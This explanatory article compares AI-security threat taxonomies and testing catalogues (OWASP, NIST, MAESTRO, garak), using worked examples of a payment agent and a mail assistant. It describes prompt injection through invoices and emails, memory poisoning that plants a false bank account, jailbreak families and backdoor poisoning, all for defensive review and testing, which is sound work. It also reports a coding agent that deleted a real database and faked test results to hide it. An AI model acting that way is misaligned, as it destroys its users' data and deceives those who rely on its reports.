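The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) looks for risks in the learning process itself. It published an analysis of a generic machine-learning process in 2020 and one of large language models in 2024. The 2024 analysis groups risks by component, and adds groups for the system as a whole and for the foundation model as a black box, according to the abstract in jmason.ie's *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (2024). Gary McGraw of BIML counts 23 black-box risks among the 81, or 28 percent. They arise from what the model's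 maker doesn't disclose, such as how it collected and cleaned its data, according to Dark Reading (2024). A company that rents a model can't remove those risks by changing its own design, but it can choose another supplier or limit what the model may do.

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) is more specific about where to act. Its *SAIF Risk Map* identifies the components where each risk enters, where people can notice it, and where they can reduce it. Prompt injection, for example, enters in the model and can be noticed there and in input handling. Teams can reduce it by filtering inputs and outputs, and during training and evaluation. The place to fix a problem is therefore often different from the place where it arises, and a list that attaches each threat to one component would hide that.

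Google's *Risks* also lists who can mitigate each risk. Only a model's makers can mitigate data poisoning, while rogue actions, meaning unintended actions by an agent, are the responsibility of those who build products with the model. A company that buys its model can mitigate 11 of the 15 risks. (Google counts jailbreaks as a type of prompt injection, so its prompt injection entry is broader than the definition used here.) Google donated the framework's data to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) in September 2025, according to CoSAI's *News & Blogs*, and CoSAI now has its own Risk Map.

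| List | What a threat belongs to | Version | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | A layer of technology | Original, February 2025; version 2, June 2026, in open peer review | Original: 50 in seven layers, 5 across layers |
| OWASP's agentic threats | A capability of the agent | 1.1, December 2025 | 17 |
| BIML's analyses | A component of a learning system | January 2020 and January 2024 | 78 for machine learning, 81 for LLMs |
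| SAIF risk map | The components where a risk enters, shows and can be reduced | Online, with an extension for agents | 15 risks, 12 components |

Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems, which its AI red team published in 2025, sorts failures by what goes wrong. It separates security failures from safety failures, and failures new to agents from those that other AI systems already had. A scheme like this can include harm that no attacker caused. Google gives the example of an agent that emails private data to the wrong "Mike" because the request was ambiguous. A reviewer who asks only how an attacker could get in will miss this kind of failure.

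The threat lists are inconsistent about whether a threat requires an attacker. OWASP's summary describes T7 as harm that arises without direct malicious input, but its longer description of the same threat begins with attackers who exploit prompt injection. A failure taxonomy avoids this problem but is less useful to an architect, because a failure such as "the money went to the wrong account" doesn't identify a part of the architecture diagram.

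### A payment agent, from drawing to threats

A company might want an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices in a shared mailbox, checks them against contracts and purchase orders in a document store, keeps notes on each supplier in long-term memory, and starts transfers through a payment tool. A finance clerk approves large payments.

The drawing has seven components: outside senders, the mailbox, the agent, the document store, the memory, the payment tool and the clerk. Eight arrows connect them. Mail goes from the outside senders to the mailbox and then to the agent, which also receives documents from the document store. The agent writes to its memory and reads from it. It asks the clerk for approval, receives an answer, and sends orders to the payment tool. One trust boundary lies between the outside senders and the mailbox, and another between the payment tool and the bank.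 A third lies inside the agent, where a supplier's text mixes with the company's instructions.

Labelling the arrows into the agent shows who can influence each input. Anyone can influence the mail, and staff write most of the documents. The memory looks internal because only the agent writes to it, but the agent records what it learns from mail. Anyone who can send mail may therefore be able to influence the memory too, which the boundaries alone would not show.

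With STRIDE, the architect asks six questions about each of 15 components and arrows, or 90 in all. Most have quick answers, and merging similar answers leaves eight threats. With OWASP's list, the architect answers yes to the first five questions and no to the sixth, since there is only one agent. That removes three threats. T11 also drops out because this agent can't run code, and T16 because the agent connects to its payment tool directly and not through a shared agent protocol. The remaining 12 entries still give 12 threats, because T2 and T6 describe the same attack here and T1 covers two different ones.

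The last column of the table marks threats that arise only between two or more components, each working as its designer intended.

| Threat | STRIDE | OWASP | Only between components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone impersonates a supplier or the clerk | Spoofing | T9 | |
| Someone edits the agent's memory directly | Tampering | T1 | |
| Nobody can show who started a payment | Repudiation | T8 | |
| A flood of mail stalls the agent or runs up its bill | Denial of service | T4 | |
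| An attacker uses rights that the agent never needed | Elevation of privilege | T3 | |
| Someone alters a purchase order in the document store | Tampering | | |
| Someone alters data on its way between two components | Tampering | | |
| Someone copies mail or contracts straight from storage | Information disclosure | | |
| An invoice contains instructions, and the agent pays a stranger's account | | T2, T6 | Yes |
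| An email plants a false bank account in memory, and the agent later uses it to pay a real invoice | | T1 | Yes |
| The agent saves a mistake of its own and builds on it | | T5 | Yes |
| The agent skips its checks in order to pay on time | | T7 | |
| A stream of approval requests wears the clerk down | | T10 | Yes |
| The agent wrongly assures the clerk that a payment is safe | | T15 | Yes |
| A model or library from outside contains malicious code | | T17 | |

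Three threats appear only with STRIDE, seven only with OWASP's list, and five with both. All five threats that arise only between components come from OWASP's list.

These numbers depend on judgement. A generous reviewer could count the invoice with instructions as elevation of privilege and the planted bank account as tampering. The reviewer would then find ten threats with STRIDE instead of eight, seven with both lists, and five only with OWASP's. The three found only with STRIDE are ordinary security problems, of the sort that OWASP deliberately leaves to other guides. They can cost just as much as the AI-specific ones. Someone who changes an amount in a purchase order can steal the same money as someone who hides instructions in an invoice, and a team that used only the AI-specific list would have missed the changed amount.

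The planted bank account shows why an architect who looks at one component at a time can miss some threats. In March a stranger sends a message with new bank details for a supplier. The mailbox delivers the message and the agent saves the details to its memory, both as designed. In April the real supplier sends a real invoice, and the agent sends the payment to the saved account. A reviewer who examined only the invoice would find nothing wrong with it, and the memory contains exactly what the agent wrote.

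*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a talk by a co-lead of OWASP's agentic Top 10 team, gives a longer example. A poisoned memory entry affects an assistant's policy check, so the assistant reports that a fraudulent supplier payment meets policy, and a finance operator approves it. On OWASP's threat list, this is T1 followed by T15. The list has separate entries and doesn't show the sequence, so the architect has to trace it through the whole diagram. Huang makes this tracing a separate step. In his example, an attacker enters through a container (a packaged program on a server), reaches the agent's data store, and poisons the data that will update the model.

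Following the arrows also helps a reviewer decide where to put a control. Several of the 15 threats end with the payment tool sending money to a new account. The company could keep a register of approved supplier accounts, prevent the agent from editing it, and have the payment tool refuse to pay any other account. This check would block payments resulting from the hidden instructions, the planted account and most impersonated suppliers, provided the thief wants the money sent to an account that isn't on the register. It would not stop the agent from paying a real supplier twice.

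Google recommends user approval for actions an agent takes on someone's behalf, along with minimal permissions and good logs. Approval alone looks weak in this design because T10 and T15 are both attacks on the person who approves.

### What a review costs, and how far to trust it

Architects can use these lists before a system is built. The company can see the need for the register before anyone has stolen money through its payment agent. A missing control also takes less work to add to a design than to a running system. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) reports that many teams are putting agents into production without threat models to match. Huang created MAESTRO, so he is not neutral, but he and Leath are describing the teams they talk to.

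The work of reviewing grows with the design. If the payment agent gets a calendar that it can read and write, the drawing gains one component and two arrows, and STRIDE's 90 questions become 108. The number of pairs of components rises from 7 × 6 ÷ 2 = 21 to 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28. Most pairs have no direct connection, but an attack can involve more than two components, as the planted bank account did with five, and the number of longer routes grows faster than the number of pairs. The work of answering OWASP's six questions grows much more slowly. Adding a calendar would not change the answers for the payment agent, which saves work but also suggests that the list would not draw a reviewer's attention to the calendar as a new way in for an attacker.

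The lists give little evidence of how often each attack happens. All 15 rows of the table look equally serious, although impersonating a supplier is an old, familiar fraud, while OWASP describes agents that deceive their users as a threat "at an early stage". BIML picks out ten of its 81 LLM risks as the most important. Huang's method takes likelihood and impact into account, but teams have to supply the estimates themselves.

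OWASP includes some real incidents among its invented scenarios. An attacker put a destructive prompt into the public code of Amazon's Q coding assistant, and Amazon unknowingly released it to thousands of developers, though the prompt failed to work. OWASP lists this under supply-chain attacks, where it clearly belongs. The next scenario under that heading fits less well, because no supplier had been compromised. A coding agent at the software company Replit deleted a real database and produced false test results to hide it, which OWASP attributes to poor separation between testing and production, tools that ran without isolation, and unchecked prompts. Sotiropoulos uses the same incident to illustrate rogue agents. People in one project placed the same event under two very different headings, so architects at different companies will probably disagree more often.

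The review also depends on how completely the system has been drawn. OWASP's worked example of an expense-claims system describes a single agent that reads claims and routes them. Yet its nine threats include a corrupted exchange between agents, a hijacked logging agent and a compromised agent in the personnel department, all of which involve agents that the description doesn't mention. These threats may well be realistic, but a reader working only from the description would answer OWASP's sixth question by saying that there is one agent, and would never reach T12 or T13. Whoever wrote the example evidently knew more about the system than the description includes. In a real company, the missing component is more likely to be one that none of the reviewers remember.

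Showing that someone can apply a threat list is much easier than showing that the list helps. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, built a prototype network-monitoring agent and used MAESTRO's seven layers to look for and address its vulnerabilities. A case like this shows that the layers can fit a working system, but not how many of the same problems a competent engineer would have found with STRIDE or with no list. To measure that, someone would have to give several teams the same design with known flaws, let only some teams use the list, and compare the share of flaws found, the false alarms and the hours spent. The design would need flaws between components as well as inside them, because the payment example suggests that the choice of list matters most for flaws between components.

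## Stating what the attacker wants, knows and can reach

An attacker-model taxonomy sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can reach. A system needs different defences against someone who can only send it email than against someone who has a copy of the model or wrote part of its training data. An architect can learn from a threat list that a stranger's email reaches the model, but not how strong an attacker the design has to withstand. The main users of attacker-model taxonomies are researchers and evaluators, who have to specify an attacker before they can test a defence.

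### Three axes for attacks on a spam filter

In *The security of machine learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues sort attacks along three axes, which they had published in preliminary form in 2006. They had in mind programs that separate harmful from harmless input, such as spam filters.

- *Influence*: a causative attack changes the data that the filter learns from, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and works only through what the attacker sends to the finished filter.
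- *Security violation*: an integrity attack gets harmful input past the filter, while an availability attack denies service, usually by making the filter block harmless input.
- *Specificity*: a targeted attack concerns one particular input, such as a single message, while an indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class.

Two choices on each of three axes give eight classes. In one example of a causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send the advertisement "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends a harmless message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that checks only which words occur can't tell the two apart. Once it has learned that the first message is harmless, it lets the advertisement through. The attack fails if the spammer sends the advertisement before the filter has retrained.

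An exploratory spammer would instead swap typical spam words for rarer synonyms. To mount an exploratory availability attack, the spammer could put the victim's address in the "From" line of a huge campaign, so that bounced messages and angry replies bury the victim's real mail. Barreno and colleagues found few exploratory availability attacks on the learning parts of systems. They suspected that an attacker with no control over training has easier ways to deny service.

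They also describe attack and defence as a game in which influence determines the moves. The defender chooses a learning method, and the attacker then chooses what to send the finished filter and, in a causative attack, some of the training data. The other two axes determine which errors harm the defender most and how many inputs they affect. A defender who knows only an attack's influence can tell whether cleaning the training data could help.

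### What the attacker knows

The taxonomy by Barreno and colleagues has no axis for the attacker's knowledge. They assumed that the attacker knows the training algorithm and often something about the training data, because they preferred to overestimate attackers. Later schemes record knowledge separately. In the NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues, a *white-box* attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and the model's structure. A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing about the system, but may be able to send the model queries and see its answers. *Gray-box* covers the cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the model's structure but not its parameters (the numbers it learned in training).

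With white-box access, an attacker can calculate which small change to an image will most mislead the model. A black-box attacker can search for the change by trial and error, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Alternatively, they can train a substitute model, calculate the attack on that, and try the result on the real one. Such attacks often transfer, so Vassilev and colleagues warn that models with openly published parameters can help people attack closed models. An attacker with only black-box access is therefore not necessarily weak.

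Knowledge is also separate from capability. An attacker may be able to read a model's parameters but not change them, while someone who contributes photos to a training set can influence a model without knowing anything about its structure.

### The entries in the NIST report

The current edition of the NIST report, NIST AI 100-2 E2025, classifies an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. It has separate taxonomies for predictive AI, which assigns labels or estimates numbers, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

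| Entry | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Training or deployment | Training (including later fine-tuning) or deployment |
| Goal | Availability breakdown, integrity violation or privacy compromise | The same three, and misuse enablement |
| Capabilities | Control of training data, the model, its inputs or its source code; query access; limits on control of labels | Control of training data, the model or resources it reads; query access |
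| Knowledge | White-box, gray-box or black-box | The same |
| Main classes of attack | Evasion, poisoning, privacy attacks | Poisoning, direct prompting, indirect prompt injection |

Misuse enablement means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system's use, which is the purpose of a jailbreak. Control of resources means the attacker can change a document, web page or email that the model will read.

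An index at the front of the report gives each class of attack a fixed identifier, which tables matching these classes to other schemes can also use. The index has 36 entries below its main headings but only 23 different identifiers, because classes such as prompt injection appear under several attacker goals. Two more identifiers, both for attacks on availability through indirect prompt injection, appear in the body of the report but not in the index.

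The NIST report uses some of the same terms as Barreno and colleagues but defines them differently. Suppose an attacker trains a spam filter to block one competitor's offer. Barreno and colleagues would call this a targeted availability attack, because the filter blocks harmless mail. The NIST report would call it targeted poisoning and class it as an integrity attack, because the model gives the answer the attacker wants on a few chosen inputs. The report uses "availability poisoning" for attacks that make a model worse in general. Counts of "integrity attacks" from the two schemes therefore measure different things.

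Privacy adds a goal different from letting spam through or blocking good mail. An attacker might only want to find out whether a certain patient's record was in a model's training data, which is known as *membership inference*.

### Three attacks, fully classified

Suppose two attackers both want a car to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The first has a copy of the car's vision model, calculates a pattern of black and white stickers, and puts them on one sign. Researchers have fooled road-sign classifiers with such stickers. The second attacker adds photos of stop signs to a public collection, each with a small yellow square on the sign and each labeled "speed limit". A developer trains a model on the collection, and the attacker later puts a yellow square on a real sign. The third attack in the table is the stranger's email to the mail assistant.

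| Entry | Stickers on a sign | Photos in a training set | Email to the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Predictive | Predictive | Generative |
| Stage | Deployment | Training, with a trigger at deployment | Deployment |
| Goal | Integrity violation | Integrity violation | Privacy compromise |
| Capability | Control of the input | Control of training data, labels and the later input | Control of a resource the model reads |
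| Knowledge | White-box | Black-box | Black-box |
| Influence | Exploratory | Causative | Exploratory |
| Specificity | Targeted (one sign) | Indiscriminate (any stop sign with the square) | Targeted (one mailbox) |
| NIST class | Evasion (NISTAML.022) | Backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015); compromising connected resources (NISTAML.039) |

The two attacks on the stop sign have the same goal and cause the same harm, but they need different defences. Training the model on altered images with their correct labels may help against the stickers. The yellow square requires the developer to check where the photos came from and look for suspicious ones before training.

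Changing one entry can also change the class. If the first attacker could only send queries, the sticker attack would be black-box evasion (NISTAML.025). If the second could add photos but not choose their labels, the attack would be a clean-label backdoor (NISTAML.021), which typically needs more poisoned photos.

The email has two identifiers, one for the method and one for the result. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate the result identifier with almost the same case, in which a model in an email program forwards messages to an attacker's inbox.

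"Targeted" also has another sense in research on altered images, where it usually means that the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model gives. The yellow square is targeted in that sense because the attacker chose "speed limit", but it is indiscriminate on Barreno's axis because it works on any stop sign.

### What a robustness result has to specify

A developer's claim that a model resists 95 percent of attacks is meaningless unless the reader knows who was attacking. The same model might resist 95 percent of attempts by people who know nothing about it but only 10 percent by people who have a copy of it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, results in this field often can't be compared because they rest on different assumptions and methods.

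Researchers have repeatedly tested defences against weak attackers, and stronger attackers have then broken those defences. Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that got past 13 published defences with attacks designed for them, and another that bypassed ten methods of detecting altered inputs. Researchers should therefore report whether the attacker in their tests knew about the defence.

It also has to name the attacker's goal. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about a single record from an algorithm's output. It protects against membership inference but gives no guarantee against *model extraction*, in which an attacker uses queries to reconstruct the model. A developer could therefore truthfully describe a model trained with differential privacy as "private" even while a competitor was copying it.

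Capabilities need numbers. Barreno and colleagues report a 1993 result by Kearns and Li about an attacker who has arbitrary control over a fraction β of the training examples. If the learner is meant to make errors at a rate of at most ε, the attacker can in general prevent this when

β ≥ ε / (1 + ε).

For an error rate of 5 percent, the threshold is 0.05 ÷ 1.05, or about 4.8 percent of the examples. This result comes from one theoretical model of learning, and some real attacks need much less data, but it shows why a claim of "robust to poisoning" is incomplete without a percentage. Claims about query access also need numbers. If a service allows 100 queries a day per account, an attacker who needs 1,000 can finish in ten days with one account or in one day with ten.

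### How much access attackers really have

Researchers can specify an attacker precisely and still choose an unrealistic one. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) compared the threat models for the six most studied attacks in AI security with how 271 practitioners said they used AI. They found that all the existing threat models applied to some systems in use, but that research was often "too generous with the attacker" because it assumed access to information that was seldom available in practice. In a talk on the survey, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in AI Security*, Grosse (2024) compared the number of queries that black-box attacks need with the number that practitioners reported as available.

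The survey's preprint, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), suggests that practitioners may worry little about such attacks because few outsiders can access their models. But an earlier survey of 139 practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), found that evasion and poisoning did occur in practice.

Real attackers also often manage without much knowledge of the system they attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that its image classifier had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to fool it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating the best change. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks,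 some by people who wore masks or used pictures of someone else. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse et al., 2024) collects 32 AI security incidents and traces many of them to failures to follow established security and privacy practices.

The 271 answers are now mostly outdated for applications like the mail assistant, because the practitioners were describing AI as their organisations used it in 2023 or earlier. Today anyone can query a public chatbot, and anyone who knows an employee's address can get text to a mail assistant by sending an email. Attacks that require only an email are therefore realistic, although it is usually still unrealistic to assume that an attacker has the complete training data.

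White-box tests remain useful because they show how a system holds up in the worst case, which is why Vassilev and colleagues recommend analysing white-box attackers. But a worst-case result is not a forecast of what ordinary criminals will do.

### What an incident responder still has to find out

After the theft of the contracts, the company's incident responders need to know when the email arrived, when the assistant read it, which files the assistant opened, and what it did next. The table records none of this. The classification would be the same whether the assistant sent the contracts within a minute or searched the mailbox for a week first.

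An attacker's entries for goal, knowledge and access can change during an attack. Vassilev and colleagues point out that model extraction is often a step towards something else. An attacker might start with black-box queries, reconstruct most of the model, and then use the copy to calculate an evasion attack. The taxonomy has classes for extraction and evasion, but no way to record that the extraction made the evasion possible.

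Responders may also never find out what the attacker knew, since logs record the queries but not the preparation behind them. If the thief got in with a stolen password, the report by Vassilev and colleagues doesn't cover that step, because it leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. To reconstruct the attack, responders need a taxonomy organised by steps.

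### Whether a fixed taxonomy can keep up

Clive Robinson, a commenter on the security blog Schneier on Security (2025), objected to the NIST report soon after it appeared. He argued that badly thought-out taxonomies become "boat anchors" that encourage wrong thinking, especially in a field where attackers and defenders keep changing their methods. In his view, a taxonomy based on a review of existing literature is out of date before anyone uses it.

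The report already contained a partial answer, which Robinson quoted. Vassilev and colleagues describe their taxonomy and definitions as a starting point, not an exhaustive list, and say NIST intends to update the report as attacks and defences develop.

An early draft of NIST's *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* had the keywords "evasion", "poisoning" and "oracle". In an oracle attack, the attacker learns about a model by querying it. The 2023 edition came out in January 2024 and the 2025 edition in March 2025. NIST lists two main changes in the 2025 edition. It restructured and updated the section on generative AI to reflect how businesses now use the technology, and it added an index of attacks and mitigations.

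NIST does not appear to have published a later edition of the 2025 report by Vassilev and colleagues. In June 2025 it noted an error on the first page of the index and left the correction for a future revision. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026), from January, still list the 2025 edition, and NIST's web page for the report lists no later one.

Robinson's objection is stronger against the classes than against the axes. The distinction between attacks on training and attacks on a finished model has lasted from Barreno's work through the arrival of language models. The classes have needed much more revision, and agents already fit them poorly. The 2025 edition has only a short section on agents and describes security research on them as at an early stage.

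The attack on the payment agent is hard to match to a named class. A stranger's email plants a false bank account in the agent's memory, and a month later the agent pays a real invoice into that account. The nearest match in the report is probably knowledge-base poisoning, but Vassilev and colleagues list that as a technique of indirect prompt injection, and a false account number contains no instruction. The report's axes still describe the attack. It happens at deployment, violates integrity, and requires control of a resource but no knowledge of the model. An evaluator who records those entries beside the identifier and edition will have a record that people can still understand if NIST later moves or renames the class.

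## Testing a system with a payload catalogue

An evaluator who has chosen an attacker, such as a stranger who can only email a mail assistant, still has to write a specific email. "Prompt injection" is too broad a category to test directly, because the assistant may obey one wording and ignore another that means the same. Testers therefore need a finer division of attacks than anyone else, and payload catalogues provide it.

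Some catalogues, such as the Arcanum Prompt Injection Taxonomy, list types of input for people to work from, while others are programs that send the inputs automatically. The free language-model scanner garak contains *probes*, which simulate attacks, and *detectors*, which check the model's answers for signs that an attack worked. NVIDIA offers garak's probes through a service called Auditor, whose default run makes about 79,070 requests, according to NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration*.

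The program scores each probe separately. garak's *Writing a Probe*, a guide for contributors, sets a minimum of about thirty varied prompts per probe, because a percentage based on one prompt means little. Even with thirty prompts, an attack that works 9.5 percent of the time would fail on all of them in about one run out of twenty (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). A clean score therefore doesn't rule out an attack that could get through if someone sent a few dozen emails.

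### Four ways to describe an input

Catalogues sort inputs by four main properties. The examples are families of probes in garak.

| Property | What it describes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the attacker wants the model to do | Repeat its training data (`leakreplay`); write malicious code (`malwaregen`) |
| Delivery route | How the input reaches the model | Inside a report, a résumé or a text for translation (`latentinjection`); as sound (`audio`) |
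| Disguise | What hides the request or makes it look harmless | Base64, Morse code or Braille (`encoding`); a role-play about a grandmother (`grandma`) |
| Method of generation | Where the input came from | A library of jailbreaks that people have used (`dan.DanInTheWild`); automatic generation (`atkgen`) |

A single input has all four properties, so a catalogue that files it under one heading leaves out the other three. For example, a probe in *Prompt Injection (OWASP LLM 01)*, part of the testing company Giskard's documentation, imitates the formatting that separates an agent's own instructions from a user's messages. A variant adds an invented, persuasive conversation. The heading gives OWASP's category, but a tester also needs to know about the forged formatting and the persuasion to work out which defence failed.

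Garak's guide advises contributors to name probes after the technique, not the goal. Some existing probes combine the two, such as one that uses the grandmother role-play to get product keys. Garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes a newer feature, still experimental in July 2026, that stores technique and goal separately. Testers can then combine any suitable technique with any goal, so describing ten of each gives up to a hundred combinations. The program reports the results in a table of techniques against goals.

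The same feature is meant to show whether the model produces the unwanted behaviour without any attack. If the model gives out product keys when someone asks for them directly, the grandmother role-play adds nothing, and a high success rate for it would be misleading.

### Counting the attacks in 932 papers

Iyer and three co-authors at Palo Alto Networks built a much larger catalogue from published research in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi et al., 2026). The company sells security products, so it benefits from evidence that existing tests leave gaps. The researchers used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract every named attack from 932 papers, the latest collected in April 2026. They included only attacks on finished models, which excludes data poisoning.

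Gemini found 6,366 mentions of attacks in 863 of the papers. The team merged aliases and duplicates, which left 2,521 groups. It dropped 161 that weren't attacks or were out of scope and sorted the other 2,360 into a tree with 507 leaves, or narrowest classes. Of these leaves, 401 contain an attack from the papers. The team added the other 106 from other security literature or its own reasoning. One of them covers instructions hidden in calendar invitations.

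The collection is large but incomplete. An independent survey cited 26 attack papers within the collection's scope, and the collection contained only eight of them, although the taxonomy did include the techniques from the other 18. In a check of 13 papers, Gemini found 76 of 85 attacks, and all nine it missed were lesser-known. That is a drawback for testers, who probably need a catalogue most for attacks they haven't heard of.

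Attack names were inconsistent across papers. GCG, a method for calculating a string of text that breaks a model's safety training, appeared under 29 names across 376 papers. AutoDAN, another way of generating jailbreaks, had 11 names across 259 papers. Two test reports can therefore use different names for the same attack, and a company that buys a second catalogue may get many of the attacks it already has under new names.

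Sixty catch-all leaves have the opposite problem, because each contains at least ten distinct techniques. Together they hold at least 600 attack groups, more than a quarter of the 2,360. The largest, for altered images, holds 126. If a tester tries one of those and the model resists it, the leaf looks tested, but the result is little evidence that the model would resist the other 125.

### How often two experts choose the same leaf

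A language model also assigned most of the attacks to leaves. Experts checked 200 of its assignments and accepted 184, or 92.0 percent. In 12 of the 16 errors, the model had assigned the attack to the right branch of the tree but the wrong leaf.

Two experts also labelled 115 attacks independently, which tests whether the scheme is repeatable. They chose the same leaf for 70.4 percent. Some agreement happens by luck, so researchers often report *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for it:

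κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two people each label 90 percent of emails "harmless" without reading them. They will agree on about 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent. If two careful readers who also label 90 percent "harmless" agree on 91 percent, their kappa is only (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

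With 507 leaves to choose from, the experts would rarely agree by chance, so the kappa for leaves is 0.70, almost the same as the raw agreement. Iyer and colleagues also grouped the leaves into 24 broader cells. The experts agreed on the cell for 86.1 percent of the attacks, with a kappa of 0.84.

In most disagreements over leaves, one expert accepted the machine's label and the other wanted a narrower one. The first expert accepted 92 percent of the machine's labels in this comparison and the second accepted 72 percent, so the reported accuracy of 92.0 percent would probably have been much lower under the stricter expert's standard. A second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, chose the same leaf as Gemini for 63.0 percent of 200 attacks and the same cell for 80.5 percent.

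Testers need the finest level of detail to run a test, but labels at that level are the least consistent. It is safest to record the exact input, which nobody has to interpret, along with a broader class for comparing results.

### Coverage of 25 percent or 81 percent

The 24 cells form a matrix of four targets and six techniques. The targets correspond to four of STRIDE's six threats. Each technique is named for how it gets past a particular defence:

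- *instructional* attacks override the model's order of priority among instructions;
- *persuasion* gets around safety training;
- *obfuscation* gets past input filters;
- *cross-modal* attacks use images or sound to avoid checks designed for text;
- *indirect injection* crosses the boundary between trusted and untrusted content;
- attacks on *model internals* interfere with the model's own workings.

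Iyer and colleagues used this matrix to check three public benchmarks (fixed sets of tests). HarmBench tries 18 attack methods on 510 harmful behaviours. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test indirect injection against agents with tools, with 1,054 and 629 cases respectively. Each number in the table is a count of leaves. The letters show which benchmarks cover a cell, and an asterisk marks partial coverage.

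| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | 78 (H*) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H*) | 0 | 13 |
| System and tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Information theft | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The benchmarks' measured coverage depends on the unit counted. They cover six of the 24 cells, or 25 percent, but those six cells contain 409 of the 507 leaves (78 + 108 + 125 + 53 + 45 + 0), or 81 percent.

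| Unit counted | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques with any coverage | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Leaves in a covered cell | 409 of 507 | 81% |
| Targets with any coverage | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Leaves in a fully covered cell | 278 of 507 | 55% |
| Cells | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Fully covered cells | 4 of 24 | 17% |

These figures don't measure the share of attacks that the benchmarks try. HarmBench has 18 methods, so it can't test many more than 18 of the 364 leaves in its four cells. Even if the two agent benchmarks tested all 45 leaves for hijacking by indirect injection, the total would be about 63 of 507 leaves, or 12 percent.

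Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells because the number of leaves reflects how much researchers have written about a problem, not how dangerous it is. That is a good reason to distrust the 81 percent. But counting cells has a similar weakness, since the cell with 125 leaves counts the same as the cell with one, and someone had to decide where to draw the boundaries between cells. Whichever unit is used, none of the three benchmarks tests service disruption or attacks on model internals, and neither do three others that the team checked.

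The team also overstates how little the benchmarks overlap. It reports that the three have no cells in common, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, and only HarmBench shares none with the other two benchmarks.

### An empty cell that two benchmarks cover

The stranger's email to the mail assistant belongs in the cell for information theft by indirect injection. That cell has no leaves, and Iyer and colleagues describe it as a gap in their collection of papers. Yet they credit both InjecAgent and AgentDojo with covering it. InjecAgent, which appeared in 2024, combines 32 data-stealing attacks with 17 user tasks to make 544 cases, more than half of the benchmark. Researchers had therefore studied this attack by then.

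According to the paper's appendices, the mismatch arose because each leaf goes into exactly one cell, but the agent benchmarks' attacks often had no matching leaf. The team placed those attacks by mechanism and goal instead, so one benchmark could occupy two cells.

The rule for hijacking probably accounts for much of the zero. An attack belongs under hijacking, not safety bypass, if it succeeds when the model carries out an action. Sending contracts to a stranger is an action, so the attack fits both hijacking and theft. The two experts faced the same ambiguity with an attack that extracts documents from a searchable store, and they placed it under different targets. A leaf such as "injection through a web page" describes a route that can be used for hijacking or theft, but it gets only one row.

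Of the 49 leaves for indirect injection, 45 are under hijacking and four are under service disruption. Iyer and colleagues think this reflects how such attacks work, but the labelling rule could have produced the same pattern even if half the attacks stole data. They acknowledge a similar problem in another empty cell, service disruption through images or sound. Their papers include altered video that makes a model produce more than 200 times as many tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes), but those attacks were placed in neighbouring cells.

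A zero in this matrix therefore means only that no leaf received that label; such attacks may already be known. Treating the benchmarks like leaves would change the headline figure only from six cells to five, or 21 percent. The effect on a test plan could be much larger, because a team that read the zero as "no known attacks" might skip the most important test for the mail assistant.

Giving each attack several labels would avoid this, as Bishop's separate yes-or-no questions did for vulnerabilities. Garak's probes already have tags from more than one scheme. AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, gives the example of a probe that checks whether a model will output a harmless file used to test antivirus software. The probe has two tags, one for an information leak and one for an adversarial example.

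### Turning a broad risk into a test set

The mail assistant's developers might start from OWASP's category Sensitive Information Disclosure. They would first need to restate it as an event a program can recognise, such as contract text being emailed to an outside address. They could put a fake contract with a unique phrase in a test mailbox and search the outgoing mail for that phrase. Checking only the assistant's reply to the employee would miss the theft, since the reply may still be a good summary.

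Next the team chooses routes and disguises that fit its design. Suppose there are three forbidden events, four routes (the body of an email, an attachment, a calendar invitation and a quoted older message) and five disguises, including none. That makes 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 combinations. With thirty inputs for each combination and three runs per input, the team needs 5,400 runs. If the assistant can't open attachments, the team can drop a quarter of the runs.

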